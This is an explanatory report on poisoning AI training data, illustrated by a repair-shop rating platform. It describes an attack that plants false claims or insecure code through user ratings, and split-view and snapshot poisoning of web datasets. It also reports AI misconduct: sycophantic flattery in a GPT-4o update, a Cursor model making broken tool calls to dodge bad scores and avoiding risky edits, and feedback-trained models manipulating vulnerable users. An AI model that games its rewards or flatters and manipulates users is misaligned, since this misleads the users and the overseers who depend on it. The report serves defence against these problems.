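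If β is 0.1 and z is 0, doubling the probability of a reply with a thumbs-up lowers its loss from 0.5 to 0.483, while doubling that of a reply with a thumbs-down raises its loss from 0.5 to 0.517. Training therefore favours the replies that users liked.

### Why ratings seemed safe

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons developers considered ratings low-risk. A few malicious ratings should be outweighed by the honest ones, and users cannot write the replies the model learns from. Many researchers also believed that training on ratings changed a model's tone and style but not its knowledge.

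Honest ratings offset false ones only if they concern the same subject. A thumbs-up on a pasta recipe does not correct a false claim about a repair shop, and very few people may ask about that shop, receive the false claim and rate it poorly.

Users also have some control over the replies through what they ask. An attacker can word a request so that the model sometimes gives a true reply and sometimes the false one the attacker wants, then give the false replies a thumbs-up and the true ones a thumbs-down. The false reply has to appear sometimes for the attacker to rate it, but if it always appeared, a thumbs-up would teach the model little.

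### Planting false claims with thumbs-up marks

Hillel and colleagues tested this attack on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated replies, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from a public set of ordinary feedback. Some of the poisoned replies described invented animals, such as a "wag" that lives in African jungles. Others reported false financial news or contained code that skipped a security check.

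To measure the effect, the researchers asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement. It chose the false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's requests had also included the test question. When the researchers wrote false records directly into the training data, the model chose the false statement 97% of the time.

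The model's general ability hardly changed. Its score on a shortened general-knowledge exam went from 63.2% to 62.9% in the test with direct write access, and stayed around 60% when the attacker could only submit ratings.

Honest feedback gave little protection. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned replies among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. Souly and colleagues likewise found that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share.

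Limiting the number of ratings per account would not raise the cost of an attack much. The main tests used 200 poisoned replies, so with a limit of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts, which would cost $10.40 at 26 cents each.

### How much the experiment proves

Testing the model with a choice between two statements makes the attack look stronger than it was. A model that picked at random would choose the false statement half the time, so the rise from 5% to 51% in the test about wags shows only that the model stopped favoring the true statement. The 65% result shows a modest preference for the false statement. In the financial news test, the model already chose the false headline 34% of the time before any poisoning.

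Results were much weaker for most subjects when the model answered in its own words.

| False content | How it entered the data | Two-choice test | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Direct write access | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animals | Ratings | 65% | Little or no effect |
| Financial news | Ratings | 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | Ratings | 53% | 60% |

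Even with 40% of 5,000 replies poisoned, the researchers saw no clear effect on open-ended answers about animals or news. With 5,000 of 10,000 replies poisoned, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. A poster for *LLM Hypnosis* at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference gives similar figures for large amounts of data, 11% for animals and 8% for news.

The code result is the most worrying because it appeared in open-ended answers with only 200 poisoned replies. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model do something it can already do more often than to teach it a fact that contradicts what it has learned. If so, it might be easy to make a chatbot that can already name 200 repair shops recommend one of them more often.

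The effects look much weaker with DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, than with KTO. The DPO figures were only 11% on the two-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers, though Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable.

Nobody appears to have repeated the attack on a newer or larger model. The researchers checked their results on another model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5-7B. They used GPT-5 only to confirm that the attacker's requests could produce the false reply, and the requests did so 43% of the time. A poisoned share of 10% would be enormous on a popular chatbot. A test with 10,000 honest ratings cannot show what happens with millions.

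OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides separate evidence that rewards in one narrow setting can change a large model's answers elsewhere. GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins because the reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, such mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to replies with them. The attack on Zephyr relies on the same kind of spread, although no user planted the goblin habit.

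### Tay repeated what people told it

Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016, is a common example of data poisoning. Microsoft's engineers gave it a basic grasp of language from public data and material written by comedians, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. They expected it to learn the rest from its conversations. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

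Many of Tay's worst tweets were copies of what users had told it to say. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Tay would repeat almost anything if a user told it to "repeat after me". Copying a sentence on request requires no learning, so these tweets do not show that the model had changed. Tay also gave other offensive replies without such a request. It is not publicly known whether the copying was built in or learned.

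Tay shows the danger of learning in public more clearly. It could immediately use what it learned, so Microsoft had no chance to test each change before people saw it. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and it tweeted about drugs before getting stuck in a loop.

### A ChatGPT update that went wrong without an attacker

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

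OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

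OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally gave good results.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone.
- No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

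OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later said "this was the wrong call". The user trial was flawed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the update had trained on. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. A release test needs at least some measures that do not depend on user ratings.

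Han and colleagues propose a check that has the same problem. Their reward model scored each new chatbot's replies to 10,000 fixed prompts, and across ten versions the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They suggest blocking any release that lowers this score, provided the developer also checks helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The score would be little use against false hearts, because a reward model trained on them would give the attacker's replies high scores.

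Harm may also affect too few users to show up in an average. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* found that models trained to please users learned to manipulate those most vulnerable to it. Letting outside annotators overrule the users' ratings reduced the manipulation in some settings but made it subtler and harder to detect in others.

### A flat benchmark and a changed answer

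A release test is a fixed set of checks that a retrained model must pass before it replaces the current one. It should include general benchmarks, which can reveal broad damage but can easily miss a planted answer to one question.

Suppose the repair-shop platform adds a chatbot that recommends shops and learns from thumbs-up marks. Its benchmark has 1,000 questions about cars, only one of which asks where to get brakes repaired in the dishonest owner's town. An attack changes only the answer to that question.

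| Test | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 general questions, share correct | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| The brake question asked 100 times, share of answers recommending the owner's shop | 2% | 60% |

The benchmark score falls by one question, which nobody would investigate. A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, and if there are 100 questions that it gets right half the time, its score will typically vary by about five questions even without an attack. Asking the brake question repeatedly would show beyond doubt that something has changed, but the platform would have to think of asking it.

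### Holding ratings back before training

The platform could wait 30 days before training on new ratings, to allow time to find fake accounts and discard everything they submitted. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends monitoring how fast ratings arrive and comparing that rate with the rate in a normal period. Its example of a warning sign is a 400% jump in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region or range of internet addresses.

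If replies that recommend the owner's shop normally receive ten thumbs-up marks a week, a jump of that size would bring the total to 50. An attacker who spread 200 false marks over a year would raise the weekly total only to about 14. If honest marks arrive at random, 14 or more would occur by chance in about one week in seven, so the delay helps mainly against attackers who add their marks quickly.

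The platform could also set aside ratings of replies that mostly repeat the user's own request. This would make the attack on Zephyr harder, but it would lose honest ratings from people who asked the chatbot to correct or translate their writing.

Waiting to train on users' responses makes them less useful, because the model may have changed since then and might no longer give the replies they concern. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a faster approach at the coding company Cursor, which retrains its coding model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours.

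Cursor tests each new version before release, but unwanted behaviour still developed. The company originally discarded examples in which the model had called a software tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and Cursor noticed the drop in edits through monitoring.

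Five hours is enough to run automated tests but leaves little time to investigate suspicious accounts. A developer could train quickly on whether people keep the code a model writes, but wait before training on ratings of replies that recommend a company or state a disputed fact.

### Comparing models with and without the newest ratings

The platform can train two candidate models the same way, but leave the newest batch of ratings out of one. If only the model trained with the new ratings starts recommending the owner's shop, those ratings are the likely cause. Some differences arise by chance, so it helps to train the model without the new ratings twice and see how much the two versions differ.

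This doubles or triples the cost of training, which may still be affordable. Han and colleagues trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model on 256 processors in one to two days. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, one comparison model would cost about $12,300 to $24,600.

A slow attack can get past this comparison. If the owner adds a few false marks every week, most of them will be in both candidates' data. The platform should therefore also compare each candidate with a much older version, such as one from the previous year, and check for any unexplained change that has built up.

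OpenAI's experience is a reason to test the exact model that users will receive, with all its changes combined. Developers also have to repeat this test for every update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's current answers cannot guarantee how it will behave after further training.

### Asking about likely beneficiaries

For each of its 200 shops, the platform can write a few questions a customer might ask and count how often each candidate recommends the shop. It should include open-ended questions because the two kinds of test gave such different results for Zephyr. It should also keep the questions secret, add new wordings regularly and never train on them.

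If a harmless update has a 1% chance of setting off the alarm for any one shop, testing 200 shops will produce about two false alarms per release. The platform can ask the questions about those shops again and investigate only the ones that set off a second alarm. If the two rounds are independent, false alarms fall to about one in every 50 releases.

An attack on a general chatbot could benefit too many parties to list. Its developer could keep permanent test questions on subjects where false answers would do the most harm, such as medicines, elections and investments, and choose others based on the newest ratings. For example, if answers about an invented animal that hardly anyone had mentioned before suddenly received 200 ratings, the developer should test the new model's answers about it.

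If there is a reward model, the platform can check it before training the chatbot. It could score pairs of replies that differ only in the shop's name, and look for a name that consistently gets a higher score. When OpenAI traced the goblins, it similarly compared replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that didn't. It found that the Nerdy reward tended to score the replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

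### Releasing in stages and keeping the old version

A staged rollout gives the new model to a small share of users first. Suppose the repair-shop chatbot has 20,000 conversations a day and 1% of them use the new version. The new version then handles 1,400 conversations a week. If 2% of those are about brakes in the owner's town, the platform will see 28 relevant replies. The poisoned model will recommend the shop in about 17 of them, compared with about one for the old model.

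Rare subjects could easily go unnoticed at this stage. A question that comes up once in 10,000 conversations would reach the new version about once every seven weeks, so the platform still needs its fixed test questions. It also has to decide what to measure during the rollout. In OpenAI's small trial, real users did talk to the sycophantic model, but the company was looking at whether they liked it.

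If a problem appears only after full release, the quickest remedy is to restore the previous model. OpenAI concluded on Sunday, April 27, that the update was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. To act this quickly, a platform needs to keep the old model ready to run and practise switching back to it.

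Restoring the model does not clean the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so it had the same habit, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it. The repair-shop platform should label every rating with the version of the chatbot that wrote the reply. It can then leave out ratings collected while a faulty version was running and identify which later models need retraining.

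## Protecting stored records from unauthorised changes

A shop owner needs 75 false ratings to raise the shop's average from 3.6 to 4.2. An employee who can edit the database could raise it to 4.21 by changing ten of the shop's one-star ratings and seven of its two-star ratings to five stars. The checks on new ratings would not detect the edits because no new ratings had arrived.

People other than employees can change stored records, since contractors often have similar access and attackers steal logins. Software can also damage records. For example, a nightly job that removes duplicates may have a bug that deletes honest ratings. Read access alone can help an attacker. *AI Integrity* describes a hypothetical case in which spies steal engineers' logins at an AI company, study its data filters, and publish poisoned code that passes them.

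### Biba's rule and why learning systems break it

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report that Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, describes one of the best-known models for protecting stored data. The model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level, based on how far others can trust it. Under the strict version, a program may read only data at its own level or higher, and may change only data at its own level or lower.

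If a program s reads item o₁ and then writes to item o₂, the two rules together require

level(o₂) ≤ level(s) ≤ level(o₁)

The same holds for every further program that passes the information on, so low-trust data can never influence high-trust data, however long the route.

The repair-shop platform can't follow this rule everywhere, because its scoring program has to read low-trust ratings from strangers and publish scores that customers rely on. Any system that learns from outsiders has this problem. The platform can still apply the rule to data that no outsider needs to influence, such as gold questions, release tests and the list of staff permissions. The program that collects forum comments, for example, should not be able to write to any of them.

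Biba also described looser versions. In one, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. Biba found that this has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs to change. Another version lets programs read anything without losing their level, but makes each program responsible for checking what it reads. A third blocks nothing and only labels each item with the lowest level of anything that may have influenced it. This last version would suit the platform's models, because a model trained partly on forum comments would carry the forum's label, and staff would know not to use it for decisions that need better data.

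### Clark and Wilson's approved procedures

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a model based on business practice. It allows untrusted data to enter a system through an approved program, which must either turn the data into a valid record or reject it. The platform's checks on new ratings serve this purpose.

*Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) summarises the model as nine rules. People may change trusted data only through approved programs, and only a security officer may decide who runs which program on which data. The system must confirm each user's identity, log every operation and divide duties between people. Each program must leave the data in a valid state, and a separate procedure must check that the data match the real world.

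Their example of divided duties is purchasing at a company. One person requests the goods, another places the order, a third receives the delivery and a fourth authorises payment. An employee who wants the company to pay for goods that never arrived would need an accomplice.

The repair-shop platform could divide its work like this:

| Action | Who starts it | Who approves it | What the program does |
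|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rating | The customer | Nobody, if it passes the checks | Stores the rating with its account, booking and time |
| Correct a rating | The customer who wrote it | Nobody, if it passes the checks | Adds a new version and keeps the old one |
| Delete a rating | Support staff, after a complaint | A moderator | Marks the rating as withdrawn and records the reason |
| Approve data for training | The data manager | An auditor who can't edit ratings | Freezes a copy |
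| Train a model | An engineer | A release manager, after the release tests | Reads only the frozen copy |
| Change a check or a permission | A programmer or manager | The security officer | Records the old and new settings |

An owner who wanted ten one-star ratings removed would now have to deceive or bribe two people. A company with three employees can't fill all these roles, but it can at least require a second person for deletions. Automated jobs need limited permissions just as people do, so the job that looks for duplicates should have its own login that lets it mark a rating as a suspected duplicate but not erase it.

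The platform can also check each shop's star total every night. The total should equal the previous night's total plus the stars from new ratings, minus the stars from withdrawn ratings, adjusted for logged corrections. The 17 altered ratings would raise the shop's total from 360 to 421 with no logged correction to explain the increase.

However, the logins that administrators use to maintain the database can usually bypass the approved programs. An administrator who changes the ratings may also be able to change the log.

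### A hash chain over four ratings

Protecting stored records requires a cryptographic hash function, which is stricter than the kind used to partition them. Even a small change to the data gives a completely different number. SHA-256, a common choice, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result.

A hash chain connects each record to all the earlier ones by feeding the previous result into the next calculation. A toy version that is easy to check by hand starts with 3. For each rating, it multiplies the previous result by 10, adds the number of stars, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. In this example, the ratings are 4, 1, 5 and 3, and an administrator later changes the 1 to a 5.

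| Rating | Original stars | Original chain | Chain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 54 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 21 |

The chain now ends in 21 rather than 9. If the administrator had deleted the second rating instead, it would have ended in 58. The toy function has only 97 possible results, so it would not stop a real attacker. A real chain would cover the whole record, including the account, shop and time.

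A chain stored only in the database offers little protection, since an administrator could alter a rating and recalculate every result after it. The platform therefore has to keep the latest result somewhere the administrator can't change, for example by sending it to an outside auditor every night. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) notes that someone can also edit or regenerate training logs afterwards without leaving evidence. It addresses this by storing a short summary of the logs on a blockchain, a public ledger with no single owner. A blockchain is useful when several organisations don't trust each other to keep the record, but one company and its auditor don't need one.

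A chain also makes legitimate deletion harder, and people sometimes have a legal right to have their data erased. The platform can build the chain from each record's hash instead of the record itself, then erase the record and keep the hash. It should add a random number to each record before hashing and erase that number with the record. Otherwise, someone could recover an erased rating by hashing all five possible ratings and comparing the results with the stored hash.

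### Proving that one rating is included

To verify a hash chain, an auditor has to recalculate all of it. A Merkle tree makes it possible to check a single record with much less work. For four ratings, it works as follows:

1. Hash each rating separately to get A, B, C and D.
2. Hash A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD.
3. Hash AB and CD together. The result is called the root, and the platform publishes it.

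A customer who wrote the third rating can calculate C from it. If the platform supplies D and AB, the customer can calculate CD and then the root, and compare it with the published root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) notes that the number of hashes in such a proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. For the platform's 20,000 ratings, the proof needs 15 hashes, or 480 bytes with SHA-256.

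This lets customers discover that someone has removed their ratings. Few would check, but a few may be enough. If each of the ten customers whose one-star ratings were deleted has a 5% chance of checking, there is a 40% chance that at least one will notice. The platform must show everyone the same root, though, or it could give customers proofs for one dataset and train on another.

A changed Merkle root shows that the data has changed but not which part. Systems that split a file into fixed-size chunks can trace the change only to a numbered chunk, according to *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026). The paper's design follows the rows and columns of the data, so a failed check points to a particular row or column.

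### Signed versions and a log of every training run

A digital signature shows who approved a version of the data. The auditor signs the root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If any rating changes, the root changes and the signature is no longer valid. The database administrator must not hold the secret key, since anyone who has it can sign a false version.

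*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) extends this to a whole pipeline. Each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it, and the training program checks the root before loading any data. If the root doesn't match, training stops.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, similarly recommends a signed, append-only database, in which users can add entries but not overwrite old ones. Whoever makes a revision should sign it, and the database should store it as a new entry. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies want user feedback to meet the same security standards as other training data, so the platform's thumbs-up marks need this protection as well as its star ratings.

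An operator also needs to know which data went into which model. *OVIG* (2026) describes a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat a training run. It includes:

- the Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset
- the random seeds, which fix the software's random choices
- the order in which the model sees the data
- the learning rate and other training settings, including numerical precision.

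The trainer commits to all this before starting. Otherwise, an engineer could try many random seeds and report only the one that favoured a particular shop.

The log alone does not prove that the training happened as described. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* states that its own design protects the records but does not prove that the calculations were correct. An engineer could log the signed dataset and then train on a different one. Repeating part of the run, as *OVIG* proposes, could expose the switch.

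### A perfect record of a false rating

Like access controls, these methods can't detect a rating that was false when it arrived. The platform will hash and sign the owner's 75 false ratings of five, and every later check will confirm that nobody has altered them. Clark and Wilson's rule that data must match the real world covers this problem, but no calculation on the stored data can enforce it, so someone has to investigate a sample of the records.

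NSA, CISA and FBI also give advice on false data, and some of it is weaker than their advice on storage. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, but this did not stop the backdoor that Souly and colleagues later planted. They also suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, but a slow attack by the shop's owner would then be mistaken for drift.

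### Web datasets that change after listing

A hash protects a record only against changes made after someone calculates the hash. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how attackers can exploit datasets whose contents nobody hashed at collection. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user of the dataset downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. By then some of the web domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and put up different images. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who trains on it see different data.

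At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. To test the effect, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on that copy. The model then gave a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time.

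The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset they studied and counted the requests, without serving any images. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. When they searched two datasets for signs of a real attack, the only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

The remedy is to publish a SHA-256 hash of every image with the list and discard any download that doesn't match. Six datasets now do this, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool. Publishing hashes only helps if people use them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

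Checking images against exact hashes also rejects many harmless ones. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites resize and recompress images, which changes the hash just as an attack would. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but attackers can craft poisoned images that still match.

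The repair-shop platform should avoid the problem with its forum comments by saving a copy of each comment when it collects it, and training on the copy instead of downloading the page again. It can do this because text takes up little space.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but AI developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site. An edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the page stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the program copied English articles in a fixed order on the 1st and 20th of each month, so they could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a page.

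The researchers compared these predictions with how long past edits had survived, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they thought blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. Poisoning a small fraction of that 6.5% could still be enough for a targeted attack.

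Wikipedia could protect about 90% of its articles by copying them into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours, because editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Researchers estimate that a day's wait would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Neither measure works well against subtle edits or on pages that few people watch.

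The researchers told Wikipedia about the weakness before publishing. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and the FBI still recommended both measures to Wikipedia and other collectors and described split-view and snapshot poisoning as viable threats. Progress on image datasets has also been uneven, and three large ones released after the first version of the study had no hashes.

The repair-shop platform could have the same weakness if it copies its ratings for training every Sunday at midnight. An owner could post false ratings at 11.55 pm and delete them ten minutes later, leaving almost no trace on the public page. Copying the ratings at a random time would help, as would leaving out ratings less than a day old.

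### A vandalised map label that passed review

In August 2018, users of Snapchat, Foursquare and the bike-hire service Citi Bike saw New York City labelled with an antisemitic name. All three used maps from Mapbox, which takes some of its data from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. According to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018), an OpenStreetMap user entered the name on August 10. Other volunteers quickly reversed the edit and blocked the user, but it had already entered Mapbox's review process.

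On August 16, Mapbox's software flagged an edit that renamed New York. Villarreal (2018) reported in *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name* that the vandal had attempted more than 80 changes and that the company's system held all of them for human review. Reviewers blocked every change except the New York edit, which one of them approved by mistake. The new name appeared on customers' maps on August 30 and stayed there for four hours.

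Writing for Mapbox that day in *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, Gundersen said the software had flagged the label because it belonged to a major map feature. It did not treat the wording as a further risk, because the word "Jew" appears in many legitimate labels. Mapbox corrected the map 57 minutes after a customer reported the problem, though some phones may have kept showing the old label from memory.

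The change went through the approved procedure, so hashes and signatures would not have helped. The weakness was that one person could approve it. Gundersen wrote that the design had allowed "a human to be a single point of failure". Mapbox suspended its human review system, stopped updating the map during an audit, and planned to have more than one person review changes.

A second review is worthwhile when there are many changes to check. State of the Map's *Can we validate every change on OSM* (2018), a set of conference slides, reports that Mapbox flagged 1,000 to 2,000 changes a day and measured its reviewers' accuracy at over 99% in selected cases. If reviewers get 1% of flagged changes wrong, they make 10 to 20 mistakes a day. Two reviewers working independently would both be wrong about the same change only once every five to ten days. The benefit is smaller if the second reviewer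 can see the first one's decision and tends to accept it.

Mapbox could also have rechecked the label against OpenStreetMap before publishing it. According to TechSpot's *Data vandals changed New York City to Jewtropolis on Snapchat maps*, a member of OpenStreetMap's data working group said that the vandalism was 20 days old and that only people using an old copy of the data would still see it. The repair-shop platform should likewise compare its frozen copy with the live ratings just before training, and investigate any ratings that customers or moderators have withdrawn since the copy was made.

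## Auditing records and repairing a corrupted model

An audit rechecks accepted records against evidence from outside the database. It can find false ratings that passed every check on arrival, partly because evidence builds up over time. By June, an account that looked normal in March may have rated the same six shops as 40 other accounts. The auditor should be someone who can't edit the ratings and gains nothing if they turn out to be genuine.

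The way to audit a record depends on its type. An auditor can ask a customer for the invoice behind a rating, have an expert relabel a review, or compare location reports with counts from a roadside traffic counter.

### How many ratings to check

Suppose the shop has its 100 honest ratings and the owner's 75 false fives, and an auditor checks five of the 175 at random. The chance of finding at least one false rating is

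1 − (100/175 × 99/174 × 98/173 × 97/172 × 96/171) = 94%

If the auditor draws the five from all 20,075 ratings on the platform, the chance is only 1.9%, and reaching 94% would take about 750 checks. Sampling by beneficiary is much more efficient. Here, that means choosing a shop first and then checking some of its ratings.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false rating. If half of them fool the auditor, five checks succeed 70% of the time and ten checks 91%. An owner who rented phone numbers to open accounts probably can't answer calls to those numbers months later, but many honest customers won't pick up either. An invoice that matches the payment processor's records is better evidence. An owner who booked jobs from fake accounts would have real payments to show, so the auditor should also ask which car the shop repaired.

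An auditor can't tell from one false rating how many others there are or who wrote them. An auditor who checked 30 of the shop's ratings would typically find 13 false ones, and could then estimate that between 27% and 59% of all the shop's ratings are false. Even 27% would mean 47 false ratings, too many to be a few customers' mistakes.

If the auditor only visits shops whose scores have jumped, a patient owner can avoid attention by adding two false ratings a week. The platform should also pick some shops to audit at random. If it picks ten of the 200 shops each month, that owner would have about an even chance of being audited at least once during the 60 weeks the attack takes.

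### Signals that guide an audit

The auditor can use patterns in the stored data to help choose the other shops. Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) describes software that examines sign-in patterns, review history and connections among accounts, listings and transactions. The connections matter because a review can look authentic until someone sees which other accounts its writer acts with.

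Every such pattern can have an innocent cause.

| Signal | How false ratings produce it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of ratings | The owner adds dozens in a few days | A discount or a mention in the local news |
| Many accounts on one device | The owner runs them all from one phone | The shop hands customers a tablet at the counter |
| Linked payments | One card pays for many bookings, or the shop returns the money | A taxi firm that has its whole fleet repaired there |
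| Accounts that rate only one shop | The owner opened them for that purpose | Most drivers use one garage |

An owner could hide the last signal by having each account also rate three other shops. But there are about 1.3 million ways to choose three shops out of 200, so 75 accounts that all chose the same three would stand out even more, unless those were the only other shops in town.

Combining signals helps identify false ratings. Suppose 60% of false ratings show a certain signal but only 5% of honest ones do, so it is 12 times as common among the false. With 75 false ratings among 20,000 honest ones, a rating with this signal still has only a 4% chance of being false. If it also shows a second, independent signal of the same strength, the chance rises to 35%. But signals are often related. A family that shares a phone probably shares a payment card too, so those two signals together are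 weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

Paid reviewers are harder to find this way because they are real people with their own phones. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who recruit reviewers openly on Facebook, offering free products or commissions for five-star reviews. The refund may be the only link between such a review and the seller, and it may not pass through the platform.

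Some businesses also pay their own employees for positive reviews, and Tripadvisor (2025) linked 360,000 removed reviews to such businesses. Ratings that name an employee might therefore deserve a closer look, although grateful customers may name employees too.

### What review platforms count

Review platforms publish the most figures on false records, but the platforms count different things. Google's figures are in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, a blog post by its product manager Samantaray (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) has Trustpilot's latest figures.

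| Platform and year | What it counts | Number | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, 2025 | Reviews that broke its policies, "blocked or removed" | Over 292 million | Roughly 23%, given just over 1 billion published |
| Amazon, 2025 | Suspected fakes blocked | "Hundreds of millions" | Unknown |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | Fraudulent reviews | 2.7 million | 8.7% of 31.1 million |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | Fake reviews removed | 7.8 million | 11% of 70 million |

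Google's 23% is not comparable with Trustpilot's 11%, because a review can break Google's policies without being fake. Amazon reported blocking more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, but its wording a year later is less precise and doesn't show whether the number rose or fell.

A fake review that stays up for a month has already influenced customers and perhaps a model, so the timing of removal matters. Amazon's figure covers reviews it stopped before they appeared. Google's 2025 total combines reviews blocked before publication with those removed afterward, but in 2024 Google removed the "vast majority" of 240 million reviews before anyone saw them, according to its *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*. Of the fake reviews Tripadvisor caught in 2022, it stopped nearly three-quarters before publication, according to Travel Tomorrow's *Tripadvisor Transparency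 Report reveals 4.4% of reviews are fake*.

Tripadvisor's software rejected 7.3% of all submissions in 2024, or about 2.3 million reviews. Even if all of these were fraudulent, at least 400,000 of the 2.7 million fraudulent reviews must have passed this automatic check and been found another way. Trustpilot's software caught more than 90% of the fakes the company found, but that figure may include reviews caught after publication.

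Outsiders can count only the reviews that disappear after publication. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Reviewflowz, which sells review-management software. The company collected every review on about 9,000 US and European business profiles each morning for two weeks in August 2026. At that 1.95% rate, a billion new reviews would lead to about 20 million deletions in the first week, or 7% of Google's total for 2025. This fits Google's statement that it stops most bad reviews before publication. The comparison is rough because Google also deletes older reviews, and most of the study's figures exclude six brands whose mass removals made up a third of all deletions.

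One-star reviews were among the most likely to disappear, so some of the missing reviews may have been honest complaints. Reviews that named an employee disappeared no more often than others, although Google had told businesses in April not to have staff ask for such reviews.

### Why removals don't show how many fakes remain

If a platform catches a share d of its fakes and removes R of them, the number it misses is

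R × (1 − d)/d

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews, but that total doesn't show how many remain. If it was 90% of all fakes, about 870,000 remain, or 1.4% of published reviews. If it was half, another 7.8 million remain, or 12.5%. The company's own 90% figure is the share of detected fakes that software caught. Nobody knows what share of all fakes was detected.

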